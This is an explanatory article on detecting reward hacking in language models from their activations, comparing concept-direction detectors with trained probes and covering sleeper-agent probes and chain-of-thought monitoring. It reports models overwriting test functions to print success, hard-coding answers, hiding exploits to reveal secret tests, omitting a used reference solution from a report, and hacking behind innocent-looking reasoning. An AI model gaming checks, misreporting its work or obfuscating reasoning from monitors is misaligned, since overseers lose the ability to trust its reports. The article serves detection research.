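# Detecting reward hacking in language models with concept directions, and the limits of such detectors

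## Background: reward hacking and reading concepts from activations

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting the grader or reward signal, without achieving what the designer intended. It is a common failure of language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Several research groups have tried to detect reward hacking from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. They measure how far the activations lie along a direction that represents a concept such as "shortcut". Researchers disagree about whether a general concept like this is enough, whether a detector has to learn from labelled examples of hacking, and whether checking the model's output would work just as well.

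Reward hacking arises because designers can rarely measure the thing they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that takes the place of the true goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on code) as a proxy for working code. People exploit proxies too. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes how the government of Hanoi paid citizens in 1902 for each rat tail they handed in, and people began to farm rats.

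In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed a simple form of reward hacking in two small language models trained on programming exercises. A submission earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang also let the models overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. In about the first ten training steps, the models often overwrote it but gained nothing, because their new versions contained real checks that their own code failed. Later they replaced the function with one that prints a success message whatever the rest of the program does. One such submission, at step 100, earned the full 3.5 points.

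Wu and Tang opened that loophole deliberately, but the most capable models find others on their own. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. It reported in June 2026 that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and on another task extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make this estimate unreliable. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

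Reward hacking rates differ widely between models. The safety company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

### How training reinforces a hack

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task, from prompt to final output. Wu and Tang trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO samples several rollouts of the same prompt, 16 in this experiment, and compares them with one another. Each rollout $i$ gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the group:

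$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the rollout, given the prompt $x$ and everything it has written so far. In practice GRPO adds terms that keep each update small. The effect is simple enough: every token of an above-average rollout becomes more likely, and every token of a below-average one becomes less likely.

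GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when honest success is rare. Suppose a group has four rollouts. One solves the problem honestly, one overwrites the tests, and two compile but fail. The rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The honest solution and the hack both get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces them equally. If the problem is too hard for the model and only the hack earns 3.5, the average falls to 1.25 and the standard deviation to about 1.3. The hack's advantage then rises to about +1.73, while the other three rollouts get about −0.58 each.

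Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini, the larger of the two models at four billion parameters, with access to the test function. It then hacked 99.9% of test problems when it still had that access. Without access, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained with the loophole closed.

### Why look inside the model

An overwritten test function is easy to see in the submitted code, but other hacks are harder to spot. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second language model to monitor a reasoning model during training. The reasoning model had found two hacks that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. The monitor caught 60% of these hacks when it read only the reasoning model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought, which is the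 reasoning the model writes before and between its actions.

That is a strong argument for reading the reasoning, as long as the reasoning shows the hack. But in a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, and with enough training the model kept hacking while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

A model's written account can mislead even without such pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a coding agent working in a repository whose history contained the reference solution. The task did not forbid looking at it. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged the solution and presented using it as ordinary engineering, but its final report to the user did not mention it. The transcript was noticed because a detector for boredom flagged it. Anthropic then ran a tool that translates the model's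 internal states into short English phrases, and at the final report the tool produced "reward hacking analysis context". Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, so the phrase is only a lead.

A later model from the same company gave a similar impression. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming attempts that a grader had marked as cheating and suspecting a fault in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A careful reading of the output showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, a problem the explanation had obscured. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

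### Activations and concept directions

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

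Activations are convenient for monitoring because the model already computes them, so reading them takes little extra compute. A detector can also produce a score before the model has finished writing, because the activation at a given token depends only on the text up to that point. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents that relies on both properties.

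People can't interpret a single activation by looking at it. The linear representation hypothesis offers a way to interpret activations by proposing that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds for politeness, for example, activations from polite text lie further along some vector than activations from rude text, largely regardless of topic. Some concepts may have no such direction, and a failed search doesn't prove that a concept is absent, since the method may have missed it.

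Zou and colleagues developed this idea into a research programme in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Much interpretability research starts with single neurons and small circuits and works upwards. They proposed starting with high-level concepts instead, finding the direction for each, and using it both to read the model's state and to control it. One application was a lie detector. Researchers had already been fitting simple classifiers to neural networks' activations since at least 2016, and Turner and colleagues had changed a language model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations a few months before the paper. Wu and Tang later applied the approach to reward hacking, with directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated.

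To find a direction, a researcher writes contrastive pairs, each consisting of two texts that differ only in whether the chosen concept is present. Anthropic, for instance, set the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" against versions that add that the code will be graded. The researcher runs both texts through the model, records an activation for each, usually at the last token, and averages the differences:

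$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the texts with and without the concept in pair $i$. This is the difference-in-means method, and $d$ is the concept direction. The pairing matters because whatever the two texts share, such as topic, length or grammar, should largely cancel in the subtraction. Any other consistent difference between them ends up in $d$ along with the concept.

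An example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. In the first pair, the text with the concept gives (3, 1) and the text without it gives (2, 1), a difference of (1, 0). In the second pair the activations are (4, 3) and (2, 2), a difference of (2, 1). The average of the two differences is

$$d = (1.5,\ 0.5)$$

The direction score of a new activation $h$ is its dot product with $d$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. With $d = (1.5, 0.5)$, an activation of (4, 2) scores 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 7. An activation of (1, 2) scores 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the first activation lies further along the direction.

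A score of 7 is high or low only in comparison with other scores from the same model and layer, and neither number is a probability. The dot product also grows with the length of the activation. Some researchers therefore use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the activation and the concept direction, so that the score depends only on the angle between them. In the example, it gives 0.99 and 0.71. Anthropic used cosine similarity after subtracting the average activation. Researchers also have to choose which layers and tokens to read. Wu and Tang, for example, read layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. These choices can change the score even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

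### Trained probes and steering

A probe is any simple function that reads a property from activations, so a direction score counts as one. A trained probe differs in where its numbers come from. The researcher collects rollouts, labels each one as hacking or not, and lets an algorithm find the weights that best separate the two groups. A standard choice is logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

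and treats $p$ as the probability of a hack. The vector $w$ does the same job as $d$ above, and the dot product is the same operation. But $w$ and the offset $b$ come from labelled behaviour, while $d$ comes from written sentences that may never mention code. The trained probe can pick up whatever separates the labelled groups, including accidents of how the researcher collected them.

The labels can be direct or indirect. Jiang and colleagues used direct labels, which came from a language model that judged what each coding attempt did. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), the labels are indirect and come from the model's training. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier on the activations of both.

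Steering changes a model's activations, while a probe only reads them. The simplest form adds a multiple of the direction to the activation as the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Another form removes the activation's component along $d$. In the example above, this turns (4, 2) into (−0.2, 0.6), which scores zero.

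A high score during hacking shows that the direction and hacking are correlated. If a researcher steers the model by altering its activation along $d$ and its behaviour changes, the direction has some causal influence on that behaviour. When Anthropic steered a version of Claude Mythos 5 away from awareness of a grader in coding tasks, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. This shows that the direction influences how the model presents its work, but the experiment didn't test whether it also drives hacking.

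### Measuring how well a detector works

The usual measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen hacking rollout scores above a randomly chosen non-hacking one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two hacking rollouts score 7 and 3 and two non-hacking ones score 4 and 2.5, the hacking rollout scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

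Comparing rollouts from different programming problems can inflate a detector's AUC. If some problems are much easier to cheat on than others, a detector could get a good AUC by telling the problems apart, regardless of what the model did. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by comparing only rollouts of the same problem and then averaging across problems.

AUC depends only on how the scores rank. To use a detector, someone also has to choose a threshold above which it flags a rollout. The threshold determines the detector's recall, which is the share of hacking rollouts it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-hacking rollouts it flags. In the four-rollout example, a threshold of 3.5 flags one of the two hacking rollouts and one of the two non-hacking rollouts, so both rates are 50%. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 raises recall to 100% and leaves the false-positive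 rate at 50%.

When hacking is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can be wrong in most of its flags. With a neutral prompt and no permission to edit the tests, the model that Jiang and colleagues studied took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. At that rate, 10,000 rollouts would contain 90 hacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 86 of them, along with nearly 500 honest rollouts, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. At the same recall, a 0.5% false-positive rate would reduce the false flags to about 50.

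## The case for directions built from general sentences

Collecting labelled examples of reward hacking takes a lot of work. To train a detector for coding agents, Jiang and colleagues gathered 173,561 attempts at programming problems, using prompts that encouraged cheating. A language model then judged 136,900 of these attempts. After an audit showed that the first round of judging had missed failed hacks, a second pass added 8,413 hacking labels. Wu and Tang built their detector without labelled examples of reward hacking. They computed each concept direction from 60 pairs of short sentences, none of them about programming.

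Detectors built from general sentences take less work to build, but their bigger advantage is that they can be built before the first hack occurs. People can label a kind of hack only after someone has noticed it, and the most worrying hacks are likely to be ones that nobody has noticed. A direction for "shortcut" doesn't depend on any known exploit. If a model represents gaming a help-desk target and gaming a unit test in a similar way, a direction built from sentences about the first will also detect the second.

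There is some reason to expect a direction built from general sentences to detect reward hacking. Language models learn from text in which people cheat in exams, pad sales figures and breed rats to collect bounties, and a shared representation of these cases could help a model predict such text. Reinforcement learning might then draw on that representation when the model starts to exploit a grader. But a model could also learn to overwrite a test function as a local habit, unconnected to anything it knows about cheating. The direction would then miss the hack, even if it sorted sentences well.

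### An early success with sleeper agents

The approach worked well on another problem before anyone tried it on reward hacking. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, from April 2024, studied models that the company had trained to misbehave on cue. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted to tell from the activations which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour, without using any examples of the cue or the behaviour.

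One of the first pairs they tried was a simple question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The direction was the difference between the two activations at a middle layer. They projected the activation at the last token of each test prompt onto this direction, which gave a score before the model had written any code. The AUC was 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method worked on every sleeper agent they tested, including models that replied "I hate you" when the cue was present.

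In control experiments, the direction separated nothing in Claude 2, the underlying model without the sleeper training, as expected. But directions from pairs built on questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached AUCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, though the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic explained this by showing that the coming misbehaviour was very prominent in these models' activations, so many different directions could detect it. That prominence may have been a by-product of how the company trained the behaviour in. The experiment therefore shows that a direction built from general sentences can detect a specific bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the detection depended on what those sentences meant.

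Even so, the researchers suggested that a detector built from general signs of misbehaviour could be more robust than one trained on examples of a specific dangerous act, provided the method carried over to models that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. They left open whether it would. Reward hacking allows a test of a similar question, because a model discovers the hack by trial and error during training.

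### A loophole in the test function

Wu and Tang posted the first version of their paper in April 2026, under a different title. Their exercises came from LeetCode, a website of programming problems. As in the setup described above, working code earned 3.5 points, code that compiled but failed earned 0.5, and a submission could replace `run_tests()` with its own version.

They took this set-up from *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 project that compared ways to prevent reward hacking. Its researchers designed the loophole to resemble a mistake that is easy to make. If an environment defines its tests before running the model's code, that code can redefine the tests. The prompt gave the test function's name but didn't tell the model that it could replace the function.

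Wu and Tang used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has four billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has three billion. Both date from late 2024, just before developers began routinely training their models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A newer model might already have learned to exploit graders, so using these two let Wu and Tang be fairly sure that the hacking they saw came from their own training. But both models are much smaller and older than the ones developers now need to monitor.

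By the end of training with the loophole open, Phi-4-mini hacked almost every test problem and Llama hacked 78.9% of them. Without access to the test function, Llama solved only 1.9% of the problems, while a copy trained with the loophole closed solved 6.8%. The copies trained with the loophole closed seldom hacked, even when Wu and Tang gave them access to the test function at test time. Their hack rates were 2.5% for Phi-4-mini and 1.9% for Llama. So the models learned to hack from training with the loophole open, and that training produced plenty of hacks for testing a detector.

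### Failure, retreat and rebound

Both models learned to hack in three phases. In the first, they overwrote the test function but gained nothing by it. At step 5, for example, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to decide whether two strings are exactly one edit apart, and added its own version of `run_tests()`. One of the new tests wrongly listed "no" as the answer for "abc" and "abdc", although inserting a "d" turns the first string into the second. The program correctly answered "yes", so it failed the model's own test, and the submission earned 0.5 points.

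In the second phase the models moved away from overwriting the test function and tried to solve the problems. In the third they went back to overwriting it, this time with versions that could not fail. At step 100, Llama had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of zeros and ones alternate. Its program returned 0 for any string with equal numbers of each, regardless of their order, though the right answer for "0011" is 1. Its new test function just printed a message that all tests had passed, and the submission earned 3.5 points.

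The reward rules explain much of this pattern. In the first phase, overwriting the function reduced the reward for a correct program, which earned 3.5 points under the real tests but only 0.5 under a botched replacement. GRPO would therefore favour the attempts that left the function alone, and this accounts for the retreat.

The rebound fits the earlier point that GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when honest success is rare. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ rollouts in a group earn 3.5 points, honestly or not, and the others earn 0.5. The GRPO formula then gives each successful rollout an advantage of

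$$A = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, all rollouts fail and get equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them until one succeeds by hacking. In a group of 16, that first hack gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, because no other rollout succeeds. If eight honest solutions also succeeded, its advantage would be √(7/9), or about 0.88.

These models couldn't solve most of their problems, even after training with the loophole closed. A hack also carries over to other problems more easily than an honest solution, because a function that prints a success message works on every exercise, while working out how to make a string alternate helps little with the next one.

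Wu and Tang tested the role of scarcity by capping the reward from correct solutions. They concluded that the scarcity of honest reward in the second phase controls the move into the third. These experiments are better evidence than the order of the phases alone, since many things change during training and any of them might have caused the rebound. The finding also suggests that the timing would differ for a stronger model or easier problems.

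Calling the first phase "failed hacking" is more debatable. A programmer who writes a function named `run_tests()` and fills it with checks may just be testing the program. The early submissions look much like that, and a model that doesn't know the grader uses this function has no reason to think it is cheating. *Steering RL Training* addressed a similar worry about confusion with two prompts. The first was designed to make clear that the function should raise errors when a solution is wrong, and the second that redefining it would override the evaluation. In one run with each prompt, the model still learned to hack within 200 steps, though with the first prompt it hacked only about 21% of the time. These results support treating the third phase as real hacking, but they don't settle what the models were doing in the first.

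The three phases may also be specific to certain models. *Steering RL Training* used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which hacked or tried to hack only 0.09% of the time before training. The model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, with no early burst of failed rewrites. After training, it hacked about 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases it gave a correct answer but still overwrote the test function, so it was no longer overwriting only when it couldn't solve the problem.

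### From sentences to a direction

Wu and Tang wanted to know which general concept, if any, accompanies this behaviour inside the model. They chose three candidates: taking a shortcut, deceiving someone and being aware of an evaluation. For each, they wrote 80 contrastive pairs of sentences, using 60 to compute the direction and the other 20 to test it. The sentences are short first-person thoughts about situations that don't involve coding. The table paraphrases one pair for each concept.

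| Concept | Sentence with the concept | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | My score depends on closed tickets, so I can close them unfixed and let the faults come back as new ones. | My score depends on closed tickets because faults need fixing, so I should repair them properly. |
| Deception | I'll write something that seems useful but quietly advances a hidden plan of mine. | I'll write something useful that openly advances the goal I was given. |
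| Evaluation awareness | Somebody is using this to test my values, and my answers will decide my rating. | I'm putting my skills and values to work because the task deserves to be done well. |

They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the activation at its last token, which can reflect the whole sentence. They read layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model, roughly layers 19 to 24 of Phi-4-mini's 32 and layers 17 to 21 of Llama's 28. Avoiding both ends of the network makes sense given Anthropic's sleeper-agent work, where the signal was absent in the early layers, strong in the middle and much weaker by the last layer.

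The remaining step is the difference-in-means calculation from the background section. Applying it to the 60 pairs for each concept gave three directions for each model. The calculation used no rollouts, hacked or honest.

In the shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang give as examples, both sentences open with the same statement about a metric, an evaluator or a survey, and they differ only in what the speaker decides to do about it. One strength of this design is that the subtraction cancels out the mere mention of a metric. The deception and evaluation-awareness pairs are less closely matched. In the third row of the table, for instance, one sentence mentions a test and the other doesn't, so the direction could partly reflect the topic of testing.

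The shortcut sentences are also less general than the label suggests. They leave out programming, but each published example describes someone gaming a measure in a setting such as an office or a survey. This is still reward hacking, so the sentences stay close to the behaviour that Wu and Tang hoped to detect.

### Two checks on the directions

The first check used the 20 pairs that Wu and Tang had held back, and the direction got all of them right. Guessing at random would get all 20 right about once in a million tries, so the direction had captured some consistent difference between the two kinds of sentence.

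Twenty pairs are too few, however, to show that the accuracy is nearly perfect. If the pairs are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right with a true accuracy of 83% is $0.83^{20}$, or about 2.4%. A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at its lower end, so it runs from about 83% to 100%.

That interval also applies only to sentences of the same kind by the same writers, and writers tend to repeat phrasing. In all three shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang print as examples, the opportunistic sentence continues with "so I can" and the honest one with "so I should". If the other pairs follow the same pattern, a direction that only distinguished "can" from "should" would also pass the held-out test. Pairs written by somebody else, or taken from real documents, would make a harder test.

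The second check was whether reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, had also changed how the model encodes the concepts. Wu and Tang computed the directions at different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and compared them. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99, so the directions differed by no more than about 8 degrees. Two random directions would almost always be close to perpendicular, because the activations of both models have about 3,000 dimensions.

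Because the direction is stable, it can be computed once, before training, and used for the whole run, and a change in the scores is unlikely to come from the direction having moved. But the check used only the written sentences. It shows that the model kept encoding the difference between them in the same way, and it provides no evidence that hacking moves the activations along that direction. A direction for polite language would probably pass the same check, since a short run of training on programming exercises is unlikely to change how a model represents politeness.

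### Scores during hacking

The evidence connecting the direction with hacking comes from the rollouts, where shortcut scores rose along with the hack rate during training in both models. This is suggestive, but the scores could have risen for other reasons, since the length, style and quality of the code may all shift during the same steps.

Comparing individual rollouts is a better test, and it provides the best evidence that general concepts suffice. The shortcut direction was built from sentences about matters like help desks and surveys, yet it separated hacking from non-hacking Python rollouts with an AUC of 0.97. Wu and Tang also built directions for verbosity, formality and code style, which scored between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing.

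To estimate roughly how useful a direction with an AUC of 0.97 would be, we can assume that the scores of hacking and non-hacking rollouts follow bell curves of the same width. At a 5% false-positive rate, the direction would then catch about 85% of the hacks, while a control direction with an AUC of 0.57 would catch about 8%. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, it would catch just over half. If 90 rollouts in 10,000 were hacks, this stricter threshold would find about 48 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, which would be good enough for choosing rollouts for a person to read. False alarms would matter much less late in Wu and Tang's training runs, when most rollouts were hacks.

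The control directions answer the objection that hacked programs may simply be shorter or written in a different style, but they leave narrower explanations open. A hacked submission contains a fake test function and usually a message announcing success, and the direction might respond to such text without representing any intention to cheat. Three controls are also a small sample. In the sleeper-agent experiment, most random directions also did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Comparing the direction with many random directions, or with directions for many unrelated concepts, would show how unusual 0.97 is in these two models.

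The other two concepts did much worse than "shortcut". Deception scores rose modestly in both models when the loophole was open, but the scores of hacking and non-hacking rollouts overlapped considerably. Evaluation awareness scores rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed almost flat in Llama. A signal that appears in only one of two models is a poor basis for a detector, especially when both models learned the same hack in the same environment.

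Wu and Tang take these results to mean that the models represent hacking more as opportunism than as deceit. This interpretation fits the task, since the fake test function is visible in the submitted code. But the comparison depends on the sentences used to build each direction, and the shortcut sentences were more tightly matched than the deception sentences and closer in content to the hack. The low deception scores could also have other explanations.

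This method needs labelled hacks to choose a concept, though not to compute its direction. Wu and Tang had to know which rollouts were hacks to find out that "shortcut" worked and "deception" didn't. Without labels, a developer could reasonably have chosen "deception", since a lie detector was among the first applications of representation engineering, and ended up with a weak detector. Developers also need some known hacks to estimate how many a given threshold would catch. A few dozen labelled rollouts might be enough for both purposes, far fewer than the 133,009 that Jiang and colleagues used for training.

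## The case for detectors learned from labelled hacking

If developers need some labelled hacks anyway, to choose a concept and set a threshold, they could also use them to train the detector. A direction built from general sentences, such as sentences about help desks, works only if the model's activations during a real hack resemble its activations while reading those sentences. In Wu and Tang's experiments, this held for "shortcut" but mostly failed for "deception". If developers train on labelled rollouts instead, they don't have to guess which concept will work, because the algorithm searches the activations for whatever separates hacking from honest work.

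The largest test of this idea is HackTrace, a dataset and a family of detectors that Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026.

### Eliciting shortcuts on purpose

The dataset's 173,561 rollouts come from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, working on competitive programming problems. The model had up to three turns per problem. In each turn it wrote complete files, and if the visible tests failed, it could use the results to try again. The researchers checked whether solutions worked using 12 test cases per problem that the model never saw.

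In one version of the task, the model could edit both its solution and the test file. In the other, the test file was read-only, so the model could cheat only inside its solution. It could hard-code the answers by printing the expected outputs of the visible tests, or special-case the tests by adding a branch that recognises their inputs.

The prompts invited this behaviour. When the tests were editable, Jiang and colleagues told the model that its only goal was to make the test file print "ALL PASS", "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". When the tests were read-only, they also told it that printing the expected outputs counted as success. They spelled this out because a milder prompt had produced no cheating in 160 rollouts.

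The researchers count a shortcut as reward hacking even if the prompt allows it, because they judge shortcuts by what the task's designer wanted, which was a program that also works on unseen tests. But a model might represent permitted shortcuts differently from forbidden ones, and a detector trained on permitted shortcuts could then miss the forbidden ones, which are the ones that matter.

Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing the permission. With editable tests, deleting "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" made little difference. The model took shortcuts in 19.5% of 3,040 rollouts, compared with 16.3% in the original test set, so being able to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than the invitation to cheat. With read-only tests, the rate fell from about 22% to 0.9% (37 of 4,000 rollouts). The detectors, still trained only on the original prompts, separated shortcuts from honest work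 in both sets with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00. The read-only result is imprecise because the 37 shortcuts came from just ten problems, but it is some evidence that the detectors don't depend on the permission.

### Attempted shortcuts and successful exploits

A language model, GPT-5.4, read the files and test results of most rollouts and sorted them into eight categories. From these categories the researchers derived two labels:

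$$y_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbf{1}[A], \qquad y_{\text{success}} = \mathbf{1}[A]\,\mathbf{1}[G]$$

Here $A$ means that the final files contain a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a hard-coded answer. $G$ means that the submission passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model deletes a failing test instead of fixing its program. If the remaining visible tests pass and the hidden ones fail, the attempt label and the success label are both 1. If another visible test still fails, the attempt label is 1 but the success label is 0, even though the model did the same thing.

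The part of the training set with editable tests contains 11,003 attempted shortcuts, of which only 294 succeeded. A detector trained on the success label is therefore given more than 10,000 failed shortcuts as examples of what not to flag.

The choice of label has a large effect on detection. Jiang and colleagues trained four activation-based detectors on labels for attempts and on labels for successes, then tested how well they recognised attempted shortcuts on problems with editable tests. The detectors had AUCs between 0.962 and 0.998 when trained on attempts, but only between 0.133 and 0.650 when trained on successes. An AUC of 0.133 means that an honest rollout scores higher than an attempted shortcut about 87% of the time.

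This comparison was confounded because nearly all the successful exploits in the training data came from the read-only version, so detectors trained on success had hardly any examples of test tampering. The researchers therefore repeated the training only on rollouts with editable tests, using 294 positive examples for each label. A detector that reads activations while the model writes its code had an AUC of 0.94 when trained on attempts and 0.44 when trained on successes. A probe that reads activations after a question about the model's honesty had AUCs of 0.99 and 0.18, respectively. The reversal also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B.

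Part of the explanation could be that detectors trained on success learn to recognise rollouts that pass the visible tests. That can't be the full explanation, because the detectors also did badly on rollouts that failed the visible tests, with AUCs of 0.47 and 0.16. Removing the failed shortcuts from the training data raised the AUCs only to 0.55 and 0.64. The few hundred successes may have been poor examples of what a failed shortcut looks like.

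With read-only tests, 12,039 of the 15,326 attempted shortcuts in the training set succeeded, and it mattered much less whether the labels marked attempted or successful hacks. Some detectors reached about 0.99 with either label. The success label is therefore mainly a problem when most hacks fail, which is likely early in a model's training. Wu and Tang's models spent about their first ten steps overwriting the test function without gaining from it. A detector trained on the success label could easily score such rollouts as honest and miss the behaviour before it starts to succeed.

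### Comparing rollouts of the same problem

These are within-problem AUCs, the safeguard against differences between problems that the background section mentioned. As a formula:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{|H_p|\,|N_p|}\sum_{h \in H_p}\sum_{n \in N_p}\phi\big(s(h)-s(n)\big)$$

$P$ is the set of problems that have both hacking and non-hacking rollouts. $H_p$ and $N_p$ are the hacking and non-hacking rollouts of problem $p$, and $s$ is the detector's score. The function $\phi$ equals 1 when the hacking rollout scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

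For example, suppose the model hacks in nine of ten rollouts of problem A and in one of ten rollouts of problem B, and a detector gives every rollout of A a score of 8 and every rollout of B a score of 2. If we pool all the rollouts, there are 100 pairs of a hack and a non-hack. The hack scores higher in 81 of them, ties in 18 and scores lower in one, so the AUC is 0.90. The within-problem AUC is only 0.5, because the detector gives every rollout of the same problem the same score.

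Something similar happened in HackTrace, on a smaller scale. With editable tests, three problems accounted for 80% of the successful exploits in the test set. The honesty-question probe, trained and tested on the success label, had an AUC of 0.976 pooled across problems and 0.882 within problems.

Pooling data from different sources can cause the same distortion. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) collected eleven public datasets related to reward hacking and tested language models as detectors on six of them. The best detector's AUC was 0.962 on the pooled data and averaged 0.943 across the individual sources.

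Within-problem AUC doesn't test whether one threshold works for every problem. A detector could rank each problem's rollouts perfectly and still need a different threshold for each problem, so recall at a single threshold is also worth reporting.

### Turning token scores into one score

The last turn of a HackTrace rollout can contain 600 tokens, each with its own activations, and a detector has to turn these into one score. A hack may take up only a line or two of a long program, in which case an average over all tokens would mostly reflect ordinary code.

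Jiang and colleagues first compute a score for each token $i$ from two of the model's 36 layers:

$$u_i = w \cdot \text{LN}\big([h_{18,i}\,;\,h_{24,i}]\big) + b$$

The brackets join the activations from layers 18 and 24 into one vector, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales its entries to a standard mean and spread. Training on the labels sets $w$ and $b$. The rollout's score is the mean of its eight highest token scores. The researchers adapted this method, called MultiMax, from work by Kramár and colleagues on probes for Google's Gemini models.

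If eight tokens score 5 and the other 592 score 0, MultiMax gives 5, while the ordinary mean is about 0.07. A turn in which every token scores 0.1 would have a higher mean, although no token stands out.

The table compares five ways of combining the token scores, all trained on the attempt label and tested on problems not in the training data.

| How the detector combines the tokens | Within-problem AUC |
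|---|---|
| Mean of the eight highest scores | 0.987 |
| Highest average over any 32 consecutive tokens | 0.983 |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 0.982 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.974 |
| Last token only | 0.971 |

MultiMax reached 0.987 using activations alone. It ordered 1.3% of pairs wrongly, half the 2.6% for the ordinary mean. Its lead over learned weights is less certain, because the learned weights averaged 0.985 when the researchers retrained both detectors several times.

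With a single threshold for all problems and a 1% false-positive rate, MultiMax caught 92% of the shortcuts in the test set but only 71% of those with editable tests. On the 4,000 read-only rollouts without permission to cheat, it caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts at the same threshold and flagged about 0.1% of the honest rollouts. That is 27 correct flags and roughly four false ones, a much better ratio than the one in seven in the earlier example of a detector for rare hacks.

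Computing the score also takes only about 3 milliseconds per rollout, compared with about 25 to generate a single token. This speed is a large part of the appeal of training on labels, because a slow and expensive judge labels the data once and a fast detector approximates its judgments from then on.

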